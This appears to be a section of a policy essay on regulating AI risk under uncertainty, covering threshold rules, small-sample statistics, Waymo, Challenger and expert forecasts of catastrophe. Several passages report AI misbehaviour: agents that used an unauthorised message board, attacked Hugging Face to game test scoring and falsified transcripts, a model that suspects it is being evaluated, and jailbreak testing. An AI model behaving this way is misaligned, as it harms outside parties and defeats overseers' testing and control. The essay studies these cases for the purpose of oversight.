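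Accepting some harm is reasonable when the victims can recover or be compensated and the next version can be safer. Resilience is much less useful against a harm that nobody can undo. Layers of protection help if they fail independently. Three such layers that each stop 90 per cent of attacks would together let through one in a thousand. But if one attack in twenty exploits a weakness that all three share, about 5 per cent get through, some fifty times as many. An AI system trying to find a way out would look for such a weakness. Bengio and colleagues discuss resilience alongside technical safeguards on the models, and anyone who takes loss of control seriously will need both.

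### Rules that fix the response in advance

An if-then rule specifies a finding that would trigger a stricter duty, before anyone knows whether the finding will occur. The blueprint that Bommasani and colleagues asked for would have consisted of such rules. Someone who thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that any model will trigger the duty expects it almost never to apply, and so gives up little by agreeing to the rule. Someone who puts the chance at 60 per cent gets protection that the first person would never have voted for without the condition.

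Suppose a law covers AI models that can break into computer networks without human help. Independent testers try each model on 50 simulated company networks. If it takes over more than 10, its developer may supply it only to customers whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. The restriction lasts until a second test shows that, with safeguards, the version for ordinary users takes over fewer than 10.

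A new model then takes over 14 of the 50 networks, or 28 per cent. The developer has to tell the regulator within three days and restrict access immediately, though security firms that have passed the check can still use the model to find and repair flaws. The developer adds safeguards, and the testers try again while posing as ordinary customers. They take over two networks, or 4 per cent, and the restriction ends. None of these steps requires anyone to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

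Somebody had to choose the 20 per cent threshold, and the details of the test matter as much as the number. With only 50 networks, a score of 14 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 17 to 42 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If the law required the regulator to show with that confidence that the rate was above 20 per cent, this model would escape the restriction. If it required the developer to show that the rate was below 20 per cent, even a model that took over only 5 networks would be restricted, because its true rate could be as high as 21 per cent. Whoever writes the test must therefore still decide who has to prove what, which is the question that divides people who demand evidence first from people who demand precaution.

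The test also has to resemble the real danger because, as Régis and colleagues point out, how AI models behave in controlled tests does not always predict how they will perform in use. A model that scored low in the simulated networks and high in real ones would never trigger the duty. Testers would also have to start during development, because a rule that required the test only before release would have missed the experiments of summer 2026.

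### Measures that may be too weak

Rules that suit every estimate will seem inadequate to people with high estimates. Suppose a package of reporting duties and resilience measures costs 0.05 and prevents a tenth of the loss of 990 that a catastrophe would cause. For someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent, the package reduces the expected loss under permission from 0.99 to 0.89, a gain of about twice its cost. For someone who puts the probability at 25 per cent, it reduces the expected loss from about 248 to about 223. Both should support the package. But the second person would expect to lose only 7.5 under a permanent ban, and will regard the package as a very small part of what is needed.

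People who agree on the package will therefore still disagree about a ban, unless the package also produces evidence that changes one side's mind. This is the best reason for combining Narayanan and Kapoor's condition with Casper and colleagues' aim. The offline copies in the hospital example are worth having but give a regulator no evidence about AI, whereas an incident report might.

Even then, somebody has to act on the report. Casper and colleagues describe how industries used calls for more research to delay action on tobacco, acid rain and climate change, and a reporting law can be used the same way. A minister under pressure can announce a new database, and an agency can collect entries for a decade without deciding anything. Casper and colleagues' fifteen goals do not include a deadline for a decision or a finding that would require one.

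In *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), Microsoft, which sells AI itself, calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Many in the industry would have called that an overreaction in 2024. Microsoft is less definite about putting the most dangerous capabilities off limits. In one heading it calls for legal limits on developing and using them, but in the summary it asks for an evidence-based conversation about whether to have any. Under its plan, governments would set the standards for the tests. If those standards don't define what counts as failing and what a developer must do after failing, officials will have to decide both once the result is in and the developer has already paid to build the model.

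## How much can be learned from few cases of a changing technology

Test results and incident reports can settle an argument about risk only if there are enough of them and they resemble the situations people are worried about. Even a fairly short record can show a good deal about common harms, but it can show very little about rare ones, and even less if the technology changes while people are still collecting cases.

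### The rule of three

Statisticians have a simple rule for records that contain no failures. After n trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

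Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

Suppose an AI model refuses all 300 of the dangerous requests that testers try. Its true failure rate could still be 1 per cent, because a model with that rate would refuse all 300 about one time in twenty. If the public sent a million similar requests a day, that rate would mean 10,000 dangerous answers a day.

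*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the American research institute RAND, applied the same calculation to driverless cars. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013, so a driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no deadlier. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so showing that the fleet's injury rate was no higher would take only 3.9 million miles without an injury, which the same hundred cars could drive in two months.

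A single death would raise the requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million, and a second to about 580 million. Small improvements are harder still to demonstrate. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if driverless cars had a death rate 20 per cent below the human one, it would take about 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and 215 billion if the rate were only 5 per cent lower. But if the cars killed 80 per cent fewer people per mile, 580 million miles would usually be enough to establish that they were safer than human drivers.

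The burden of proof can decide the outcome when the record is short, as with the model tested on 50 simulated networks. After 100 million miles without a death, a fleet's true death rate could still be nearly three times the human rate. Its owner therefore could not prove the cars were as safe as human drivers, and a regulator could not prove they were more dangerous.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that nobody could establish the safety of driverless cars by test-driving them before release. They recommended simulations, small pilot schemes and rules with scheduled reviews, and expected some uncertainty to remain even then.

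### Injuries and deaths in Waymo's record

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company that grew out of Google's project, has since published an analysis of more than 270 million miles without a human driver (Waymo, 2026).

Waymo estimates that its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a difference of 841 crashes. That implies about 1,025 crashes for human drivers and about 185 for Waymo. Chance could plausibly move a count of 185 by about 27 in either direction, but even if Waymo's long-run average were 27 higher, the reduction would be close to 80 per cent. For crashes that cause serious injury or death, the estimated reduction is 95 per cent, with about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. A count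 of three is compatible with a long-run average of up to about nine, which is still far below 58.

These are a company's figures about its own product, but *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, a study by the American road-safety institute IIHS, found similar results over an earlier 50 million miles. Waymo's cars had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Their rate of all crashes was 68 per cent lower overall, but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. A good average therefore does not guarantee the same result in a new city.

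The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo's comparison combines deaths with serious injuries. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in 270 million miles, so a record with no deaths would barely show that Waymo matches human drivers, and a single death would make the record inconclusive. The national rate is also only a rough benchmark, because it includes rural roads and freeways and changes over time. It was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 and about 1.20 in 2024.

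There is an indirect argument that Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, because most deaths come from severe crashes and Waymo has far fewer of those. This is a modelled estimate, and it assumes that Waymo's remaining severe crashes are no deadlier than those of human drivers. That seems reasonable, but it could be wrong if the software had a rare, lethal fault that human drivers don't have.

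More driving will help. The mileage in Waymo's analysis grew by about 50 million between the end of March and the end of June 2026. At that pace it would reach 580 million miles in early 2028, but reaching 11 billion would take more than fifty years.

### Construction closures on the freeway

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and that a widely shared video showed one trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. The department called this "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo says that nobody was hurt. After the ban, it suspended its freeway rides in other states too.

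The 270 million miles could not have ruled this out, because Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets only. Even a long freeway record might have contained few relevant cases. Suppose a fleet had driven a million freeway miles and met a construction closure once every 10,000 miles. It would have passed only 100 closures. The n in the rule of three is the number of closures here, not miles, so even if the fleet had handled all 100 correctly, its failure rate at closures could still be 3 per cent.

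The rule also assumes that failures are independent. Human drivers misread a row of traffic cones for different reasons on different days, but cars that run the same software are likely to misread it in the same way. One unfamiliar layout can therefore cause a series of failures after a long period without any.

The department's response fitted the evidence quite well. It acted on near misses, without waiting for an injury, and restricted only freeway driving. This left the taxis on city streets, where they appear to prevent injuries. A regulator who looked only at the construction zones might have removed them from city streets too, and one who looked only at injury crashes would have had no reason to act. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* reports that the restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems.

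### The space shuttle Challenger

NASA had flown 24 space shuttle missions without losing a shuttle when Challenger broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. By the rule of three, 24 successes put an upper limit of 12.5 per cent on the failure rate (the exact figure is 11.7, as the rule gives slightly high limits for such short records). If the failure rate had been one flight in ten, the chance of completing 24 flights in a row would still have been about 8 per cent.

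The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he wrote that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

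The chance of 24 successes was 79 per cent on the engineers' estimate and almost 100 per cent on the managers', so anyone who wanted to know which estimate was nearer the truth had to look at evidence other than the flight record.

NASA's range safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs. He thought engineers might get the failure rate below 1 in 100 by taking special care in choosing and inspecting parts, but he doubted that they could reach 1 in 1,000 with the technology of the time. NASA officials rejected these flights as a reference class because the rockets had carried no crew, but they had no better one to offer.

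Engineers also disagreed with one another about the failure rate of the shuttle's main engines. Those at the manufacturer estimated 1 in 10,000, those at NASA's Marshall centre 1 in 300, and an independent consultant 1 or 2 in 100. The reliability of an engineering estimate depends on the tests and comparisons behind it, and the manufacturer had an interest in a low figure.

There had also been warning signs on earlier flights. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets, which the designers had never intended. On one flight the gas burned a third of the way through a seal's radius, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman answered that if a crack runs a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge, the design has already failed, even though the bridge is still standing. Each safe return made officials more willing to accept the erosion on the next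 flight.

Feynman also criticised how NASA had developed the main engines. Engineers normally test the materials first, then parts such as bearings, and then the complete engine. NASA had built the whole engine at once, so faults were expensive to trace. AI developers are in a similar position because training produces a complete model, and most of the search for faults comes afterwards. This is one reason nobody has an engineering estimate for AI as good as the one for the boosters.

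### New versions and new uses

Feynman's engine figures also show how much an estimate can depend on which version of a machine it covers. The main engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, or roughly once every 31 mission-length runs. But 13 of those failures came in the first half of the record, and the second half alone gives one failure in 83 runs. Engineers had since solved many of the known problems, and Feynman guessed that undiscovered faults would cause about one failure in 500 runs.

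AI models change faster than rocket engines. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes tests in which experts looked for a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting past a model's safety rules. The time they needed rose about 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours. A regulator who relied on the older model's record would have badly underestimated the newer one's protections. A regulator could just as easily underestimate a new model's risk if the model gained a dangerous ability that the old one lacked.

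Suppose a developer has released ten versions of a model and observed 30,000 uses of each without a serious failure. If all 300,000 uses count, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1 in 100,000. If only the newest version's uses count, it is 1 in 10,000. The right limit is probably between the two, because successive versions have a lot in common. A statistician could count each older use as, say, a tenth of a new one, which would give a limit of about 1 in 19,000. But nobody knows the right discount, and it might be different for each kind of failure.

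People also change what they do with a model. A company may release a model to answer questions and later connect it to email, payment systems or other programs. Even if the weights stay the same, the earlier record contains no cases of the new use. Waymo made this kind of change when it moved from city streets to freeways. With AI, customers often make the change themselves, and there are many of them. According to *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, a third of people in OECD countries used generative AI in 2025.

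### Models that suspect a test

A crash test works because a car behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. This is increasingly uncertain for AI models. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. Anthropic has found that the model's output mentions this possibility more often than that of other recent Claude models, and says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

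If a model does nothing wrong in 1,000 tests, its failure rate is at most about 0.3 per cent by the rule of three. But if its reasoning mentions in 960 of them that it may be in a test, and this affects its behaviour, only the other 40 resemble ordinary use. The limit is then 7.5 per cent, 25 times as high, and more tests of the same sort would lower it only slowly.

A model that suspects it is being tested might behave as it would otherwise. It might also suspect a test during much of its real work, in which case tests would be more representative of that work than they appear. Researchers can investigate both possibilities by making tests more realistic or by comparing them with records of actual use.

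AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) lists three ways of checking a model: audits before release, monitoring during use and investigations after an incident. A model's suspicion that it is being tested mainly weakens the audits, so regulators will have to rely more on monitoring and investigations.

### What one incident proves

In July 2026, OpenAI gave a set of cybersecurity tasks to tens of thousands of AI agents, programs that carry out work without step-by-step instructions. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 of them had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 then took part in the attack on Hugging Face, over which California has since sued OpenAI. Their main purpose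 seems to have been to learn how the test was scored, so that they could be marked as passing tasks they could not complete. In many of their written reasoning steps, they acknowledged that the attack was outside the assignment.

One case is enough to prove that something can happen. The July case showed that AI agents can organise a large attack on an outside company without a person telling them to. A single failure can also refute a very low estimate of risk. The shuttle's record of 24 successes followed by a loss was nearly 800 times less likely under the managers' estimate than under the engineers'.

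But one case hardly narrows down how often such an event will happen. One loss in 25 shuttle flights is compatible with a true failure rate from about 0.1 to 20 per cent. For the AI agents, it is also unclear which agents to count. The 700 attackers were a few per cent of all the agents OpenAI had started, more than half of those that used the message board, and, at the height of the attack, over 90 per cent of those active on it. These rates are all correct, but none of them measures how often AI agents in ordinary use attack other companies.

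The 700 cases were not independent, because about 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a single internal research model and the agents read one another's messages. If one agent's discovery led hundreds of others to join in, the attack is closer to one event than to 700.

The test conditions were also unusual. The designers estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were impossible to complete as instructed, which encouraged the agents to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI had also switched off some of its usual safeguards. The rate in everyday use might therefore be much lower. But companies do give agents impossible tasks by accident, and few look at the results as closely as METR did.

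Running the same model many times under different conditions would be an obvious way to measure the rate. METR could not do this because OpenAI had deactivated the research model and locked it away, even from its own researchers. This was a sensible precaution, but it removed the best way to find out how likely the behaviour was. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions of whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Agents had also falsified some entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined, though apparently only in small trials.

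Answering such questions requires explaining the cause of incidents as well as counting them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to establish whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would reliably remove it. This could take weeks or months. If investigators found the cause, they could check other models for it before those models did any harm, and could start building a modelled estimate from a single incident.

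Near misses are useful for the same reason, if someone looks beyond the particular fault. Agents had gained unauthorised access to one of OpenAI's internal systems on 26 June and were already leaving messages for one another. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI paused some of its tests, repaired the weakness the agents had used and erased the messages. It restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day the agents were communicating again, and three days later they were attacking Hugging Face. As with the shuttle's seals, there was a warning before the disaster, but the repair fixed only part of the problem.

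How much a single incident should change someone's mind depends on how surprising it was. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot". Suppose a regulator had thought there was a 10 per cent chance that AI agents like those involved would often join such attacks when they had the opportunity, and a 90 per cent chance that they hardly ever would. If the incident was 25 times as likely in the first case, the regulator should raise the 10 per cent to about 74 per cent.

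The same incident is much weaker evidence about human extinction. People who expect AI to remain under control could also have expected some serious accidents, so the attack gives little reason to favor either their view or the view that a catastrophe is coming. Expert forecasts are still the main source for the probability of a catastrophe.

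## Whether expert estimates of AI catastrophe can support policy

The most elaborate attempt to collect such forecasts was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The institute recruited 169 people. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI, pandemics or nuclear weapons, and the others were "superforecasters", who had a record of predicting events unusually well over periods of up to about two years.

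The organisers could not yet pay forecasters for being right about 2100, so they rewarded things they could measure sooner, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains. Participants earned bonuses for writing persuasive reasons and for predicting other participants' forecasts. The second bonus assumes that people who think harder get closer to the truth, so the best way to predict a careful colleague's answer is to work out the right one. This bonus would probably work less well in a repeat, because participants could start from the published results.

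In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor give the range of estimates for the probability that AI will cause human extinction before 2100.

| Group | A quarter of the group was at or below | Median | A quarter of the group was at or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

Under the costs used earlier, the threshold for a permanent ban is 1 per cent. The median AI expert's estimate is above that threshold and would support the ban, while the median superforecaster's estimate is below it and would not.

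Four months of argument did little to reduce the disagreement between the groups. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if the participants were patiently weighing evidence about the distant future. It is less puzzling if they were seeking support for what they already believed, with little fear of soon being proved wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried the others were.

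The sample was also unusual. About 42 per cent of the experts, but only 9 per cent of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been more open to strange-sounding arguments than their colleagues.

Very small probabilities are hard to elicit from anyone. According to *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a note by the organisers, people usually treat a tiny chance as zero but exaggerate it when asked to think about it. In a related survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the question asked for odds ("1 in ...") instead of a percentage. An institute staff member thought this affected the tournament's participants less, since they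 were more used to probabilities or already had views. Even an effect a thousand times weaker would exceed the gap between the two medians.

### The groups at 0.1 and 25 per cent

The two forecasters in the earlier cost calculations, at 0.1 and 25 per cent, correspond to real groups. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned, and asked them to find out why they disagreed. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports each group's median estimate of the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe before 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. The organisers had picked people who disagreed strongly, so the 250-fold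 gap at the start does not show how divided experts are in general.

The groups agreed on more than these figures suggest. Both thought there was about a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of very severe harm from AI within the next thousand years at 30 per cent, and the concerned group put it at 40 per cent. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group reasoned from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived.

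Each group also looked for events before 2030 that would change its mind. One of the best candidates was a finding by METR or a similar organisation that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning whether this had happened would, on average, close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the groups, so evidence may not end the argument soon. But people can agree on a policy without agreeing on a probability. The institute describes a question whose answer would move a sceptic's estimate from 1 per cent to 3.4 per cent if the event happened and to 0.4 per cent if it did not. If the threshold for acting were 1 per cent, the answer would decide the sceptic's vote, even though someone at 25 per cent would still think the sceptic far too relaxed.

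Several sceptics already considered their own estimates alarmingly high. One wrote that a 1 per cent chance of most of humanity dying called for the same response as a 25 per cent chance.

Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk. A regulator who relaxed because of the lower estimates would remove part of what had lowered them. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that this problem hardly arises with asteroids, because astronomers can estimate the chance of a collision assuming nobody intervenes. That assumption is hard to define for AI, because companies work on controlling their systems in order to sell them. Regulators therefore need two estimates, one with the proposed rule and one without it.

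### What had changed by 2026

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The median researcher put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at about 5 per cent.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026, it asked them about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within a five-year period. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and at 10 per cent if it is rapid. "Slow" means that AI remains a capable assistant, and "rapid" means that it matches or surpasses the best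 humans at both mental and physical work.

These figures do not show that slowing AI down would make a catastrophe five times less likely, because a world in which AI progress happens to be slow may differ in other ways from one in which a government has slowed it. They also do not show whether the experts have become more worried since 2022, because the tournament's 3 per cent estimate was for extinction and was not conditional on the speed of progress.

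Expectations about the technology itself have risen. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The average among superforecasters, who had been more doubtful, rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

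Experts and superforecasters nearly agree about smaller disasters. The median expert saw a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster saw a 70 per cent chance. Both gave even odds that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2035. They most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure. Forecasts therefore give regulators much firmer support for rules against disasters of this size than for rules against extinction. The survey closed on 10 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, so respondents could not take the attack into account.

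Anyone who quotes expert estimates has to check exactly what the experts were asked. *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of its expert panel, originally presented panellists' predictions of other people's judgements as the probability of an event. The institute revised it after a critic showed the mistake.

### Why past accuracy does not identify the best forecaster

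Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that regulators cannot rely on forecasters' track records to decide whose estimates of rare events to trust. One forecaster always gives the true probability. A second does the same but never goes below 1 per cent, so she overestimates the probability of any rarer event. They answer different sets of questions, and in each set the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent.

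A logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. Someone who gave 50 per cent to the outcome scores −0.69, and someone who gave 99 per cent scores −0.01. Suppose two forecasters differ only on the one question in a hundred whose true probability is below 1 per cent, where the more cautious one says 1 per cent. Her score on those questions is worse by only about 0.0025 on average, because saying 1 per cent when the truth is 0.3 per cent barely lowers the expected score. Averaged over all her questions, the difference is about 0.000025.

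Luck has a much larger effect. On Narayanan and Kapoor's figures, it typically moves the score on a single question by about 0.32. Over n questions, the effect of luck on the average shrinks to

0.32 / √n

This falls to 0.000025 only when n is about 160 million, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor say it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart. The Brier score squares the difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Squaring makes small errors smaller, so the average difference is about a third of a millionth, and the number of forecasts needed rises to about a trillion.

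So many questions are needed only if the forecasters answer different ones. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would affect both equally and cancel out. The difference in their accuracy would then be as large as the remaining effect of luck after about 40,000 questions, or about 400 if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1 per cent. Someone who gives a 1 per cent chance to each of a thousand one-in-a-million events expects about ten of them to happen and will almost certainly see none. Exaggerated estimates of rare events can therefore be detected in principle, but nobody has hundreds of past forecasts about catastrophes that resemble the loss of control over AI, and people who forecast elections well may not forecast such catastrophes well.

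Narayanan and Kapoor also think that scoring forecasters by the logarithmic rule encourages high estimates. The rule gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, but almost no penalty to one who assigns 1 per cent to something that never happens. Suppose someone thinks the risk is probably 0.01 per cent but sees a one-in-ten chance that it is really 10 per cent. Her expected score is best if she reports the average, about 1 per cent, which is a hundred times the figure she considers most likely. That average may mislead a newspaper reader, but it is the right figure for a regulator comparing expected losses, because the one-in-ten possibility accounts for nearly all of the expected harm.

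They suspect a second upward bias, since people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to study it. This is plausible, but the results so far show that forecasters underestimated AI's abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks forecasts on 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and the experts 8.6 per cent. Across four such measures of AI's abilities, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent and the experts 24.6 per cent.

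Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that anyone who trusted the tournament should prefer the superforecasters, because training in forecasting usually beats expertise. Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and participants who had been more accurate were neither more nor less worried about extinction. Forecasters who underestimated AI's progress did not necessarily underestimate its danger, because more capable AI might also improve defences. Regulators therefore have little reason, on the record so far, to prefer either group's estimate of the danger.

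### What a probability is still good for

The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* goes further, arguing that estimates of AI catastrophe can't be checked as ordinary statistics can. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt used parish records to calculate that about 36 in 100 children died before the age of six. If he had doubled the figure, the next year's records would have shown the error. But if someone gives AI a 30 per cent chance of destroying humanity, no outcome short of the catastrophe will count for or against the estimate, and after a catastrophe there may be nobody left to assess it. The essay argues instead for claims that can be proved wrong, such as a prediction that models above a certain capability will resist correction.

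Defenders of forecasting reply that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, only in vaguer words. One reader may take "a negligible risk" to mean one in a thousand and another one in a billion. Numbers can also be checked against each other, which is impossible if every event is simply called "unlikely". For example, a sceptic might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million. He might also see a 1 per cent chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will shut down the American power grid for a day, and say that he would then raise his estimate to one in a thousand. These estimates contradict each other, because a 1 per cent chance of reaching one in a thousand already contributes one in 100,000, ten times his stated total.

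Comparing such answers can also show why two people disagree. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent and the chance of the same cyberattack at 80 per cent would hardly change her mind if the attack happened, because she expected it. The attack would surprise only the sceptic, so it would be a fair test of his view of AI.

Forecasts can also help governments combine scattered evidence while they still have time to act. In December 2021, users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine before 2023 at 34 per cent. The figure rose to 45 per cent in late January and to 70 per cent by 11 February, while some commentators were still writing that Russia would not invade. A government following these forecasts would have had some warning before Russia invaded on 24 February.

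This is a good defence of forecasting in general, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of it, since they favour forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects. It is a weaker defence of the extinction figures because, unlike extinction, the Ukraine question was settled within weeks and forecasters could draw on many earlier wars and military build-ups. Checking for consistency can expose a careless sceptic, but it can't show which estimate is right, since a person can be consistent at 0.1 per cent or at 25 per cent. The most useful part of a long-run forecast is probably the list of nearer events that would change it, because a legislature can turn those into triggers for stricter rules.

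### Asteroid impacts and cybercrime losses

A regulator would not need to choose among experts if someone could calculate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this is possible for asteroids, because the frequency of impacts falls in a regular way as their energy rises. Suppose the records showed that impacts with ten times the energy were six times as rare. An impact a million times as powerful as one that happens every year would then occur about once in 47,000 years. If the true factor were seven, it would occur about once in 118,000 years. The estimate would be off by a factor of about two and a half, which is small compared with the hundredfold differences in the tournament.

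Cybercrime comes closer to this than most AI risks, because it happens constantly and victims report it. Readers can distinguish the measured inputs from the guesses in the panel's 2026 forecast of American losses, although the forecast is far from a full model of AI-assisted attacks. The measured inputs are the losses reported to the FBI, which rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The institute described scenarios of slow and rapid AI progress, and the forecasters guessed the losses in each. The median expert expected losses of $46 billion in 2031 under slow progress and $70 billion under rapid progress.

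Even the measured part leaves out crimes that victims never report. The guesses look questionable too. Reported losses grew by about 27 per cent a year between 2022 and 2025, and at that rate they would reach roughly $86 billion in 2031, well above even the median forecast for rapid progress. The experts may have good reasons to expect slower growth, but individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament did no better than a simple continuation of the trend.

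This forecast can soon be tested, unlike a forecast of extinction. For 2026 the experts expected $25 billion with slow AI progress and $31 billion with rapid progress, and both figures can be compared with the FBI's count. For 2031 the two figures differ by $24 billion. A regulator needs that difference because it is the cost the experts associate with faster AI, but it is harder to check because only one of the two scenarios will happen.

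Extrapolating from frequent small losses to a catastrophe is less reliable for cybercrime than for asteroids. Large and small asteroids obey the same physics, but an attack that disables a national power grid may require different skills, targets and motives from a fraudulent phone call. Attackers also adapt when defences improve. An estimate for biological attacks would rest on even less measurement. Testers can measure how much an AI model helps volunteers with a laboratory task, but someone would have to guess how many people would attempt an attack, how many would succeed and how far the disease would spread. Errors in those three guesses would multiply, as cautious assumptions do in a toxicologist's estimate. A regulator could still use such an estimate to see which guess affects the result most and fund research on it.

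### Belief and Plausibility

A single percentage does not show how much of an estimate is measured and how much is guessed. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, proposes that experts report this separately. He borrows his method from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics.

Lohn imagines a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Only one side is known to have a star, so the evidence supports rolling a star to the extent of 1/6, which he calls Belief. Up to four sides could have a star, because only two are known to be blank, so the Plausibility is 4/6. Someone who assumed that the hidden sides resembled the visible ones would put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3.

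An expert on AI can divide her judgement in the same way, into certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N) and ignorance (I). The three parts add up to 1, and the other quantities follow:

Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I

probability = C / (C + N)

For the die, the three parts are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. The formula gives 1/6 divided by 3/6, which is 1/3.

One expert might report [0.25, 0.75, 0] and another [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], where the numbers represent evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance. Both reports give a catastrophe a probability of 25 per cent. The first expert claims to know everything relevant and finds the evidence three to one against a catastrophe, so the Plausibility is also 25 per cent. The second has almost no evidence either way, so the Plausibility is 99.7 per cent. If a new study turned one percentage point of the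 second expert's ignorance into evidence against a catastrophe, her probability would fall to about 7 per cent, and if it turned that point into evidence for one, her probability would rise to about 79 per cent.

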